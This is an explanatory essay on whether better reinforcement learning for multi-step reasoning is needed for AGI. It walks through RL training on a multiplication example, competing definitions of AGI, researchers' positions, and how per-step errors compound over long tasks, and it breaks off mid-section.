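# Is Better Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step Reasoning a Requirement for Artificial General Intelligence?

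## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ. Most attempts to build it start from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn by predicting text. In September 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released o1-preview, a model that writes out a line of reasoning before it answers. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek released similar models within months. These reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning (RL), training in which a model makes attempts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. RL is older than language models, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, points out that it also powered the systems that mastered Go and chess.

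Researchers disagree about how much artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on better reinforcement learning (RL). Some hold that general intelligence needs multi-step reasoning, which means reaching an answer through intermediate results that build on earlier ones, and that only RL makes language models good enough at this. Others expect larger models to manage without RL, or think that RL helps but isn't enough for AGI. The argument for RL is easier to judge after seeing how each stage of training changes the way a model handles a single problem.

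### How a language model comes to multiply

Suppose a language model is given the problem 47 × 36, which equals 1,692. The model receives the problem as a row of tokens, small chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a couple of digits. For any row of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the row, and runs the model again.

Pretraining sets those probabilities. A computer goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model after pretraining, before any further training, is called the base model. Given "47 × 36 =", a base model will produce some number, but not always by the same method. A product like 12 × 12 = 144 appears so often in text that the model can recall it as a memorised pattern.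 For 47 × 36, the model may fall back on heuristics, which are rules that give the right answer in common cases without computing what the problem asks for. Seven times six is 42, so the answer ends in 2. Fifty times 36 is 1,800, so the answer is a little less than that. Both rules are sound, but the wrong answer 1,672 satisfies them as well as the correct answer, 1,692.

Shortcuts of this sort turn up in real models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes work on arithmetic in which models often treated operations as if the order of the numbers made no difference. This gives the wrong answer for a subtraction such as 47 − 36, though it does no harm in a multiplication such as 47 × 36.

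A base model that has to answer at once can also do little calculation first. Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, makes this point in an interview that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote up in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). A transformer, the network design behind most large language models, passes information through a fixed stack of layers, usually between a few dozen and a hundred, and then has to start its output.

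A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, gets around the limit. Here it might be 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. Every extra token adds another pass through the layers, and later steps can use earlier results because they are part of the text. (Anil considers this a patch on the architecture because long chains are slow and expensive.) In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, explains the idea by noting that most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but almost nobody can do it on the spot without a scratch pad.

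The model still has to learn to write good chains. One way is supervised fine-tuning, in which people or another model write worked solutions and the model trains on predicting those texts token by token until it imitates them. McGrew sees a problem with relying on human examples, because people's thoughts stay in their heads and nearly all text shows the end product of thinking and very little of the process. In a debate that 张 reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues that fine-tuning trains the model to match every token of the example, so the important ones get lost in noise. In a worked solution to 47 × 36, for example, the phrase "let us split 36 into two parts" counts as much as the partial product 282.

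RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check the result, not a worked solution. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at 47 × 36, each with its own chain of thought, and three of them reach the correct answer, 1,692. A program checks the final answers and gives those three attempts a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The training step then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the others less likely. A program can also generate and check an endless supply of new problems. The research project *RLVE* (2025) built 400 program-checked environments, each of which produces one type of problem. The smallest of its training collections contains only multiplication; the next adds division, sorting and a game, and the largest has 256 environments.

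The weakness of such a reward is that it carries little information about individual steps. An attempt that gets 47 × 30 right but then writes 47 × 6 = 272 ends in 1,682 and scores 0, so the correct first step gets no credit. An attempt that writes 1,400 and 292 for the two products, both wrong, adds them up to 1,692 and scores 1. With two steps this hardly matters over many attempts, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a mathematics problem with twenty intermediate steps, where a single reward at the end doesn't show which step led to the error. It gives this as one reason why reasoning needs a different kind of RL from the one companies use to make chatbots agreeable, which scores a whole response once for how well people like it.

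### The five premises

The case for RL as a requirement for AGI comes down to five claims.

1. A general intelligence must carry out long chains of reasoning reliably.
2. Models that learn only by predicting text rely too heavily on heuristics and memorised patterns to do so.
3. RL on multi-step problems supplies what is missing.
4. Neither more scale nor another method would supply it.
5. What a model learns on checkable problems carries over to the rest.

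"Scale" in premise 4 means more pretraining: more parameters, more text and more computing power, with no RL for reasoning.

Premises 1 to 4 would make RL a requirement. If AGI needs reliable long chains of reasoning, text prediction does not produce them, and nothing except RL would, then anyone who builds AGI will have used RL. This inference does not need premise 3, which rules out the possibility that RL is the only candidate left and also fails, leaving nobody with a way to build AGI. Premise 4 matters most and is the hardest to establish, because it is a claim about everything people have not tried yet. It is false if a much larger base model turns out to reason well without special training, or if imitating good enough worked solutions is sufficient.

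Better RL could be required for AGI without leading to it. A model could become flawless at multiplication, proofs and software yet be useless at running a company or advising a patient, where no program can score the result. If premise 5 holds, RL is a way to reach AGI as well as a requirement for it. Even then, RL may not be enough, since premises 1 to 5 are all compatible with AGI also needing something else, such as a lasting memory.

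Premise 5, on transfer, matters a little to the requirement itself as well as to the last line of the argument. Premise 1 requires reliable reasoning across nearly all cognitive work, but the direct evidence for premise 3 comes from problems that a program can check. If gains on those problems did not transfer to other work, RL would supply what is missing for mathematics and code but leave the rest of premise 1 unmet.

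### What "required" and "improving" can mean

People who say that AGI requires RL may be making any of three claims, and evidence that settles one would do little to settle the others.

The strongest reading is that RL is required in principle, meaning that no possible system could be generally intelligent without it. This seems hard to prove. A trained model is a long list of numbers, and if RL can produce a certain list, some other procedure could in principle produce the same one.

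Most of the argument is about the more modest claim that RL is required in practice. On this view, nobody will reach AGI without RL, given the computers, data and methods that builders have or can expect soon. McGrew's reason for training chains of thought is a practical one. He says that the available text lacks a record of human thinking, so the model had to work out for itself how to think. This reason depends on the data people happen to have. If people had written down all their scratch work, imitation might have been enough.

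Alternatively, RL may only be the fastest route to AGI, and other routes may be possible but slower or more expensive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, makes roughly this argument for shutting down the company's video model Sora and putting its computing power into reasoning models. In The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI*, he calls the choice a matter of "sequencing and timing" and concedes that it is a bet.

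The word "improving" implies that today's RL is not good enough, a claim found in none of the five premises. Someone could accept all five and still think that the present method needs only more computing power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, comes close to that view. In a February 2026 interview for Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that RL now scales as pretraining did, with performance on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks log-linear in the amount of training. This means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points.

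Log-linear growth means that performance keeps improving, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare training longer with RL against letting the finished model write longer chains of thought. Ord finds that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power for chains of thought takes about 10,000 times more for RL training. The early increases in RL training were affordable because they started from a very low base, and he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Amodei and Ord can both be right about the shape of the curve, but they differ on whether anyone can keep paying for the next step. Ord's ratio describes the methods that produced those particular models, so a more efficient kind of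 RL would change it. "Better" RL, as opposed to just more RL, can therefore mean RL that needs less additional computing power for the same gain.

Other complaints are about RL itself. *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) calls RL a natural candidate for AGI but lists what holds it back, including that it needs a great many attempts and that a badly chosen reward can easily teach it the wrong behavior. According to the description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher, thinks that RL is terrible and that everything else is much worse. This is almost exactly the position that AGI requires RL and that RL must improve.

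### The bet the laboratories are making

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, on which many leading AI researchers appear, described what he thinks the big AI companies are betting on. If they train AI on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of varied RL environments, he writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, "then we'll basically have built AGI". The companies hope this training will produce a general problem-solving skill that extends beyond the tasks themselves, such as the ability to make progress on an open-ended job for weeks despite errors and ambiguity.

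Patel doubts that the bet will pay off. Amodei comes closest to describing a laboratory's plans as such a bet. He told Patel in February that Anthropic does not build RL environments to teach the model every possible skill, "but because we want to generalize", and he supported this with the history of OpenAI's early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of text, which he recalls as mostly fan fiction, and what it learned did not carry over well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad range of text from the internet, and generalisation appeared. RL, he said, began with mathematics contests, has moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects this broader training to produce generalisation too.

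This is premise 5 supported by a precedent from text prediction, where every sentence on the internet is a ready-made exercise, whereas in RL someone has to build both the exercise and the checker. Checking is also the source of Amodei's one fundamental uncertainty, which concerns tasks nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel, or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He still gives about a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and he says models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

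Poolside, a smaller AI laboratory, states a related belief on its website, where it calls RL the most important scaling axis and says that scaling computing power remains the key to reaching AGI. Neither company promises that AGI will emerge once the number of tasks is large enough. That wager is Patel's own summary, though it fairly describes the direction of their spending.

### Who holds which position

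Brockman and McGrew are among the people most confident in the current approach. Brockman says it is settled that GPT reasoning models will reach AGI and that OpenAI has "line of sight" to it. In 2025, McGrew predicted that people looking back from 2035 will find no new fundamental idea beyond transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning. He also explicitly accepts premise 5, telling Sequoia Capital that working on mathematics makes the model better at legal reasoning.

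The position of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is harder to classify. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits progress mainly to computing power. He describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" an ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought, which leaves open how much of that ability RL creates. He also reports that better pretraining makes models much smarter even without written reasoning, which gives some support to doubts about premise 4, and that current methods generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than others, which raises a difficulty for premise 5.

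Three researchers at more open companies discussed the same questions in September 2026, in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Millidge can imagine AI that excels at everything people benchmark but never generalises beyond it, though he thinks this unlikely because RL already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, says each new model looks like AGI at first, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten considers it an open question how far transformers plus RL fall short of the best learner that could run on a chip.

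Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models, used to believe that large-scale RL was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. By August 2026, 机器之心 reports, he had concluded that RL had not brought AGI. Test scores had risen, but the gains did not fully carry over to dependable work outside the laboratory. He now thinks the missing foundation is a model that keeps learning after its release. He says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that until models can get themselves unstuck, "I don't think I would call it AGI". Patel has reached a similar view. He credits RLVR with making models competent enough to start work, and expects the next large gains to come from what they learn on the job.

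Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, agrees with them about continual learning but is much less impressed by language models. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he finds it strange that anyone expects expertise from a system whose weights never change once it is in use. He thinks learning from experience is essential to a mind, but he means an agent's own experience throughout its life. The RL that companies now do ends before the model is released, so his position does not support the laboratories' bet.

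Some critics reject the starting point. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence because they do not understand the physical world, have no permanent memory and cannot plan hierarchically. He favors "world models" that learn how an environment behaves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes the milder view that scaling language models will not be enough without further breakthroughs. François Chollet, whom The Decoder discusses alongside them, defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. By that measure, current language models rank very low, even if they can complete long chains of reasoning.

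## Whether general intelligence requires reasoning

Premise 1 is that a general intelligence must carry out long chains of reasoning reliably. This is hard to judge while people disagree about what general intelligence is. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester also criticises Marcus for arguing from a list of ten requirements he had named in a bet, rather than from the definition of AGI he had helped to write.

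### What four definitions of AGI require

The most abstract definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. The formal version is a sum over every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

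Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) paraphrases this as simpler environments counting more.

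Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence does not include reasoning, and they deliberately leave open how the agent picks its actions. They also reject an older definition of intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it requires a definition of abstract thinking. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. If the coins are fair, no agent can do better than one that always guesses "one head", which takes no thought. If the coins are biased, an agent can do better by keeping count of the results and changing its guess.

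Other environments do reward reasoning. Legg and Hutter mention that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. The rules of chess fit into a fairly short program, so games like it carry some weight in the measure even though playing them well takes a lot of calculation. An agent that cannot plan would therefore not reach the top score. But the scale has no passing score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as running from the simplest reactive agents to optimal ones, and notes that nobody can apply the measure directly to a real system.

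Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the single absolute scale. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, and that it only makes sense to measure AI on the range of tasks that matter to humans. He also treats skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. Developers can get a system to any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His measure of how efficiently a system learns therefore accounts for what it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the practised ones.

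This poses a problem for the laboratories' bet on RL, because practice on millions of problems builds skill in just this way. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet doesn't make reasoning a separate condition for intelligence. For him, reasoning matters as a way to handle problems unlike any in the training data, an ability his ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to test.

Google DeepMind's definition, which Legg helped to write, is more practical. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, sort AI systems into "levels of AGI" by how well they do across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most tasks, and they think this level best fits what most people mean by AGI. They judge capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think as humans do. They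 do require it to be able to learn new tasks and to be dependable, so a model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct does not qualify.

They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging", and Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update keeps that rating. Its examples, such as the original ChatGPT and Llama 2, are several generations older than the system Huang was talking about.

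In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another Google DeepMind team that includes Legg, draw on psychology to list ten faculties, among them perception, learning, memory and reasoning. They propose giving AI systems and people the same tests of each. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. If so, reasoning would be a requirement, but they present this expectation as a hypothesis and write that empirical work is still needed to connect the faculties to real-world performance. They compare AI systems with adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, a lower bar than Morris and colleagues' skilled adults. Todd's reason for the higher bar is that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random.

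*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) makes reasoning an explicit requirement. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide this into ten parts worth 10 points each. One part is on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying only on learned habits. A system with full marks for everything except reasoning would score at most 90%, short of the 100% required for AGI, and so would a system that could do everything except hear.

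By this definition, general intelligence requires reasoning, but by 2025 reasoning was no longer the main thing missing. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and nothing for inferring an unstated rule from feedback. It scored 57% overall. Reasoning accounted for only 3 of the 43 points it lacked, while storing long-term memories, where it scored zero, accounted for 10.

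The scores provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning, though. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and the sample question is about arranging a 14-day trip to three European cities. Mathematics, where GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10, is a separate category with problems at school and early university level.

The scoring has also been questioned. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average lets strong abilities hide the complete absence of others, and a stricter way of combining the same scores puts GPT-5 at about 24%. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), it is still unclear whether a test item written for people measures the same property in a machine. The scores also have not kept up with new models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal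 dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the original table.

### Reasoning as a process and as a result

Burnell and colleagues write that their list of faculties describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. Yet under "reasoning" they add that automatic pattern matching would not usually count. These claims are hard to reconcile because whether a system reasoned or matched a pattern is a fact about how it got its answer. People who ask whether AGI needs reasoning may be asking whether it must work things out step by step, or only whether it must correctly answer questions that a person would have to work out.

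In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour without reasoning. Its builders have stored every sensible conversation of that length. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with that line and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour ends. No question could expose the machine, because the builders have already stored a sensible answer to every question. Block concludes that whatever intelligence the machine displays belongs to its builders.

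Asked for 47 × 36, the machine could show its work by printing 1,410, then 282, then 1,692, without ever adding two numbers. So a good answer does not entail reasoning, even when it follows a good chain of thought.

Nobody could build this machine, however, because its table would be too large. A table of all products of two-digit numbers has only 8,100 entries, but one for forty-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10^79, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. The method children learn at school can multiply any two forty-digit numbers with 1,600 single-digit multiplications and some adding. A table for conversation would be even larger, since with only ten sensible choices for each token, there would be 10^100 possible conversations a hundred tokens long.

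So a real system that gets the right answers across such a wide range must be computing them from something much smaller than a table. This seems to me the best argument that the result requires a process, but it has limits. Heuristics are also computations, and they take little compute. And a test contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, so a model that has stored the popular ones may appear able to answer them all. This is why Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions to see whether the score drops.

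Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that if AGI needs a reasoning process, a language model's chain of thought is the right kind. They accept that earlier language models were "stochastic parrots", a term Emily Bender and colleagues coined for systems that recombine words without understanding them. Reasoning models, they argue, started by imitating people who think out loud, but unlike parrots, they can build on their own text to try different paths, detect errors and arrive at information they did not have before. Kempt and Lavie add that people often learn to reason in the same way, by copying others before they grasp the principles. In their view, understanding is useful for some kinds of reasoning but optional.

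Kempt and Lavie also report objections. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg hold that people reason from causal theories about the world, which let them reject an impossible claim even if all the data seem to favor it. A model that relies only on statistics will confuse cases that look alike but work differently. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that recreating human-level cognition computationally is intractable, meaning that it would take impossible amounts of resources even under ideal conditions. Kempt and Lavie reply that reasoning models can already correct themselves and so may be capable of more than these critics allow.

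That reply is somewhat hasty, since a model can correct its algebra without a theory of cause and effect. Still, Felin and Holweg's objection matters to premise 1 only if the lack of causal understanding makes models fail. If it does, the failures will show up in the results and count under any of the four definitions. If it doesn't, a system could be an AGI by Google DeepMind's definition without reasoning in Felin and Holweg's sense. The proof is harder to dismiss, but a problem that is intractable in general may still be manageable in particular cases.

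Kempt and Lavie also mention a result that complicates their own position. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that on certain tasks a model did as well with meaningless filler tokens as with a written chain of thought. The model needed the extra tokens, since it could not do the tasks without one or the other, but with filler it worked out the answer without putting the steps into words.

### Competence and performance

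People who can reason often fail to do so. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides were a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. He asked which cards they had to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is the vowel and the odd number, and only about one person in ten gets it. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a rule with the same logic, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and about three-quarters of their students knew whom to check.

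Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person is able to do, from performance, which is what the person does on a given occasion. The students had the competence to apply a rule of this form but did not apply it in the version with letters and numbers. Burnell and colleagues cite such research when they recommend testing each faculty in several formats, because a task's format can raise or lower the scores of both people and AI systems. This research and the example of Block's machine show that a model's answer, whether right or wrong, is weak evidence of whether it can reason.

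Premise 1 is about performance, not just competence, because it includes the word "reliably". An AI that is able to run a payroll but gets it right only one time in ten is of little use to someone who needs it done. But the comparison with people makes the premise less demanding than it sounds. Chollet points out that humans are bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers and at planning more than a few years ahead. People manage long chains of reasoning because they write things down and check one another's work. Kempt and Lavie find it odd to expect flawless reasoning from machines on problems that most people could not reason through without mistakes.

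A fair version of premise 1 is that a general intelligence must succeed at long tasks about as often as capable people do with the same tools. This is hard to deny, since so much skilled work consists of long tasks. One of Marcus's tests for AGI, which Morris and colleagues discuss, is to write a 10,000-line program without a bug. The premise then requires reasoning only in the sense of achieving such results. Block's arithmetic makes it very likely that some process must produce them, but not that this process resembles human thought.

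### Learning on the job

Reasoning can be a requirement for AGI without being the part that is still missing. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) lists reasoning among the things people once expected to be sufficient for AGI. He writes that researchers solved them one after another without reaching AGI, which he takes to mean something like automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This is good evidence that reasoning isn't enough, but it doesn't show that AGI is possible without it.

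Patel's own candidate is continual learning, or learning from deployment. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was easy to train for. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because every lab prepares its slides differently. In his view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each small part of their job. He expects human-level continual learning to take perhaps another five to ten years.

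In Patel's account, this kind of learning needs reasoning first, at least in practice, because RL has to make an agent competent enough to start work before it can learn from that work. One method he describes in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay depends on reasoning more directly. At the end of a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as a teacher, and training adjusts the weights of the original model until it makes the same predictions without that context. This works only if the teacher inferred the right lessons from the session.

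Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, co-founders of the company Oak Lab, put the steps in the opposite order in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, starting with a network that can keep learning. In their view, an agent needs such a network to form its own abstractions and keep its picture of the world up to date, and only then can it plan and reason properly. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation that it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

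The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on one new example tends to damage what it already knows. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and by regularly adding new units with random weights for the network to try out. Javed doubts that anyone could add this to an existing language model, because the model would have to learn how to learn from the start.

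Human and animal cases suggest that reasoning and continual learning are separate abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet his scores on intelligence tests stayed above average. He could reason with what he had learned before, much as a language model does after its release. Squirrels, an example Sutton often uses, learn throughout their lives how to get into bird feeders but cannot prove theorems. An ordinary office job requires both abilities, so AGI may well need both even if neither depends on the other.

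Some people reply that models don't need to change their weights, a view Patel presents fairly before arguing against it. New employees often take six months to become useful, but on this view, a model could look back at those six months if its context could hold them. Models already learn quickly from what is in their context, and contexts keep getting longer.

Patel's objection is partly about memory. The open model Llama 3 70B stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens, or about an hour of video, would take up about 320 gigabytes. In pretraining, the same model kept only 0.075 bits for each token it read, about 35 million times less. He thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, since people don't get better at their jobs by remembering every day word for word. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise treat long contexts as an expensive way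 to cover up for missing long-term memory, and one that fails on tasks with weeks of accumulated information.

I don't think this settles the matter. Patel himself says that engineers have many working ideas for shrinking the memory a context takes, and that architecture is probably not the bottleneck. Models also tend to do worse work in very long contexts, but Amodei suggested to him that this may happen because companies train on shorter ones. If long contexts turn out to be enough, the case for reasoning gets stronger, because a model would then learn on the job by reading its own records and drawing the right conclusions from them.

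### Learning from few examples

A related complaint is that AI needs far too much practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. This ability to learn from little data, which researchers call sample efficiency, is very close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

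Patel estimates that models learn about a millionth as efficiently as humans during training. Optimists reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. The speed at which a model learns within a conversation is what matters to a user, and more RL has been improving it. But Patel points out that this still doesn't let a model learn on the job, because it loses what it picks up in its context unless that gets into the weights, and changing the weights takes a lot of data. The coding tool Cursor does update one of its models from use, but that model learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it learns this from over 400 million requests a day.

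Reasoning can make up for some of the missing data. Patel's example is EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played it for two hours. For each step in the real game, it plays out dozens of simulated games. Looking ahead this way is a simple form of planning, and it uses more computation to get more from each experience. A person does something similar when thinking hard about why one business deal went wrong.

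Reasoning depends less on sample efficiency than sample efficiency does on reasoning. A model can learn to multiply or prove theorems with very poor sample efficiency, because a computer can supply as many problems as it needs. But a system learning to win court cases or elections would need sample efficiency to become good at reasoning about them, because the results come months later and nobody can rerun a case a thousand times. Premise 1 covers nearly all cognitive work, including tasks like these, so sample efficiency is a serious rival to reasoning as a requirement for general intelligence. On Chollet's definition, sample efficiency is the main requirement, and reasoning is only one means of achieving it.

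### World models

The world models that LeCun favors predict what will happen next, especially as a result of the agent's possible actions. Hendrycks and colleagues give these models very little weight. They place intuitive physics, which such models aim to capture, under visual processing, in a task that involves spotting implausible events in videos.

Of the three rivals, a world model has the closest connection to reasoning. Any plan with several steps relies on predicting the result of each step. For 47 × 36, the rules of arithmetic provide that prediction and are never wrong. Sutton makes the same point about Go and formal proofs, where AI does well because people already know exactly what each move does. Planning a product launch requires knowing how customers and competitors will react, and nobody can write down rules for that. Reasoning outside formal subjects therefore needs a world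 model, though a system that only predicts can have one without much reasoning.

Sutton adds that the field has no system that learns a model and then plans with it. EfficientZero looks like a counterexample, since it learns how its games work and then searches through simulated play. Javed immediately narrows the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. An example of such abstractions is the private vocabulary that top athletes develop for their own movements.

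Language models may also already have limited world models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. The researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so this does little to answer LeCun's point about kitchens and factories. But it shows that a system can learn a usable model of something from predicting sequences alone.

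## How errors add up over many steps

A system that is competent at every step of a task may still rarely complete the whole task correctly. The longer the task, the harder it is to achieve the reliability that premise 1 demands. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and that one wrong step ruins the result. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability

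success = (1 − e)^n

A model with a 1% error rate per step gets all three steps of 47 × 36 right 97% of the time. It completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. The model would score very well on a test of short problems, but that score would not show how rarely it completes long ones.

The formula also gives some reason for hope, because small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for the number of steps a model can complete at a success rate s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − e). A model has even odds of completing 69 steps at 1% error per step, and 693 steps at 0.1%. That tenfold increase comes from raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like a negligible gain on a benchmark of single steps.

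### LeCun's argument against next-token models

LeCun used this formula in a 2023 debate at New York University, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means generating text token by token). In his version, n is the number of tokens and e is the chance that any one token takes the answer off every acceptable path. If e is one in 10,000, a chain of thought 10,000 tokens long has only a 37% chance of staying on an acceptable path. He concluded that this could not be fixed without a major redesign. If he is right, the argument applies to RL as much as to pretraining, because a model trained with RL still writes one token at a time.

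Reasoning models now write chains of that length and often get the right answer. Either their error rate per token is very low, or the formula leaves something out. It assumes that errors are independent, that any error makes the final answer wrong, and that the model never detects one.

Many errors do not ruin the final answer. A model can word "let us split 36 into two parts" in dozens of ways, and an odd wording does no harm. A wrong partial product is more serious, but the model can still recover. If it has written 47 × 6 = 272, it can check the result by dividing 272 by 6, get about 45.3 instead of 47, and redo the multiplication.

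The effect of noticing errors is easy to calculate. Suppose a checker catches a share d of the errors and makes the model try the step again. On each attempt, the step is right with probability 1 − e, wrong but unnoticed with probability e(1 − d), and wrong and caught with probability ed. A caught error leads to another attempt, so the chance that the step finally ends in an error is

e(1 − d) / (1 − ed)

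With e = 1% and d = 90%, this is about 0.1%, and 100 steps succeed about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Fewer than one step in 100 needs another attempt, so retrying adds little work. Even if the checker also rejected one correct step in ten, the success rate would be about 89%.

Success still declines as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps it is back to about 36%, so this checker only makes tasks about ten times as long feasible. The calculation also holds only if each retry is independent of the earlier ones. A model that has firmly learned the wrong answer 47 × 6 = 272 will write it again however often the checker rejects it.

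### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave seven models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without a chain of thought. Five of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

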